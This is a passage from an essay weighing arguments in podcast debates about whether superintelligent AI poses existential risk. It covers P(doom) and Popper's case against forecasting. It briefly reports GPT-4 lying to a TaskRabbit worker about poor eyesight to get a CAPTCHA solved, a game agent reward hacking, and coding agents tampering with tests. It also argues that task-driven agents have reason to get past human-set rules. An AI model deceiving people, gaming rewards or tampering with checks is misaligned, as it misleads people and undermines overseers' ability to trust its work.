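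Plans also need someone to carry them out. The listener who described Shapira's goal-to-action mapper used the example of Andy Reid, an American football coach. Reid knows exactly what his players should do, but he would lose with a team of chimpanzees. That is true, but an AI could work through people who don't know what they are helping with. Shapira discussed a small example with Wright. In a test before its 2023 release, GPT-4 had some help from its testers in getting a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle that websites use to keep bots out. The model told the worker that it had poor eyesight.

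### Can something be dangerous without explaining anything?

So far both sides have mostly argued about minds that can create explanations. But a virus can't explain anything, and smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. This fits Deutsch's view that genes contain knowledge that evolution created without any explanations. He could add that people eventually learned enough about smallpox to eradicate it by 1980, but they had lived with it for many centuries before that. If an AI were dangerous in the way a virus is, people's ability to understand it eventually would not protect those who encountered it first.

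AI systems, including some very simple ones, have already behaved in ways that nobody intended. In 2016 OpenAI described a program it had trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners by rewarding it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets again and again. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players. More recent coding agents, told to make a program pass its tests, have sometimes tampered with the tests instead of fixing the program.

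None of this was an attempt to seize power, but it supports the readers of The Deep Dish who said that agents don't need survival instincts to be dangerous. An agent that is trying to finish a task has a reason to get past obstacles, and some obstacles are rules that people put there on purpose.

Software can also do large-scale harm without understanding anything. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and made their data unusable. The hackers were targeting Ukraine, but the program spread to companies around the world and did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. NotPetya had only the few methods its makers had given it. An AI that could find new ways into networks as it spread would be much harder to stop, and it is hard to see why it would have to be a universal explainer.

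Masrani might reply that such an AI would be a powerful tool, and that the danger would come from whoever used it. "Tools vs. Agents" was a topic of the second debate, and the hosts discussed a similar question with Wright in 2026. If AI is only a tool, arguments about its final goals are irrelevant. But Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, worries more about the power a superintelligence would give people, and how much easier it would make dangerous technologies to create, than about it escaping control, which he argues was never the fundamental danger. He thinks many people who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly concluded that there is no existential risk. Shapira (2026) likewise claims that even if developers solve the problem of goals, the resulting situation will still be lethal.

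The hosts do point to some harms from AI as a tool, but more ordinary ones. In the notes to *Disbelieving AI 2027* they recommend an article by the statistician Michael I. Jordan on the dangers of using data from AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Scientists who treat its predictions as measurements can become very confident of false conclusions. The hosts also link to Jordan's paper *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, which they describe as pushing back on "Doomerism". Jordan thinks researchers have paid too much attention to imitating a single human mind and too little to the markets and institutions in which people will use AI. These concerns are sensible, but neither is about what someone might do with an AI expert at breaking into computer networks.

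### Can anyone put a number on it?

Shapira puts his P(doom), the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, at about 50%. Masrani rejects such figures, using an argument from Popper. Nobody can predict what people will come to know, because anyone who could describe a future discovery in full would already have made it. Since the growth of knowledge changes the course of history, nobody can predict that either. In their notes to the first debate, Chugg and Masrani also link to evidence that forecasts more than a year ahead are poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. The notes also cite superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter questions, who put P(doom) at around 1%. Citing that figure is odd if such numbers are meaningless, though it may only have been a way to answer Shapira on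 his own terms. Popper's argument does show that nobody can forecast the content of a discovery, but people still have to decide what to do. Someone who refuses to spend an amount C on a precaution that would prevent a loss L is acting as if the probability of that loss were below C/L, even if they never state a number. Masrani could say that people should decide by criticising the explanations behind each option. That is good advice, but they would still have to judge how seriously to take the explanations that survive. And unpredictability is no reason to expect safety, because nobody can predict that people will discover how to control a superintelligence before someone builds one.
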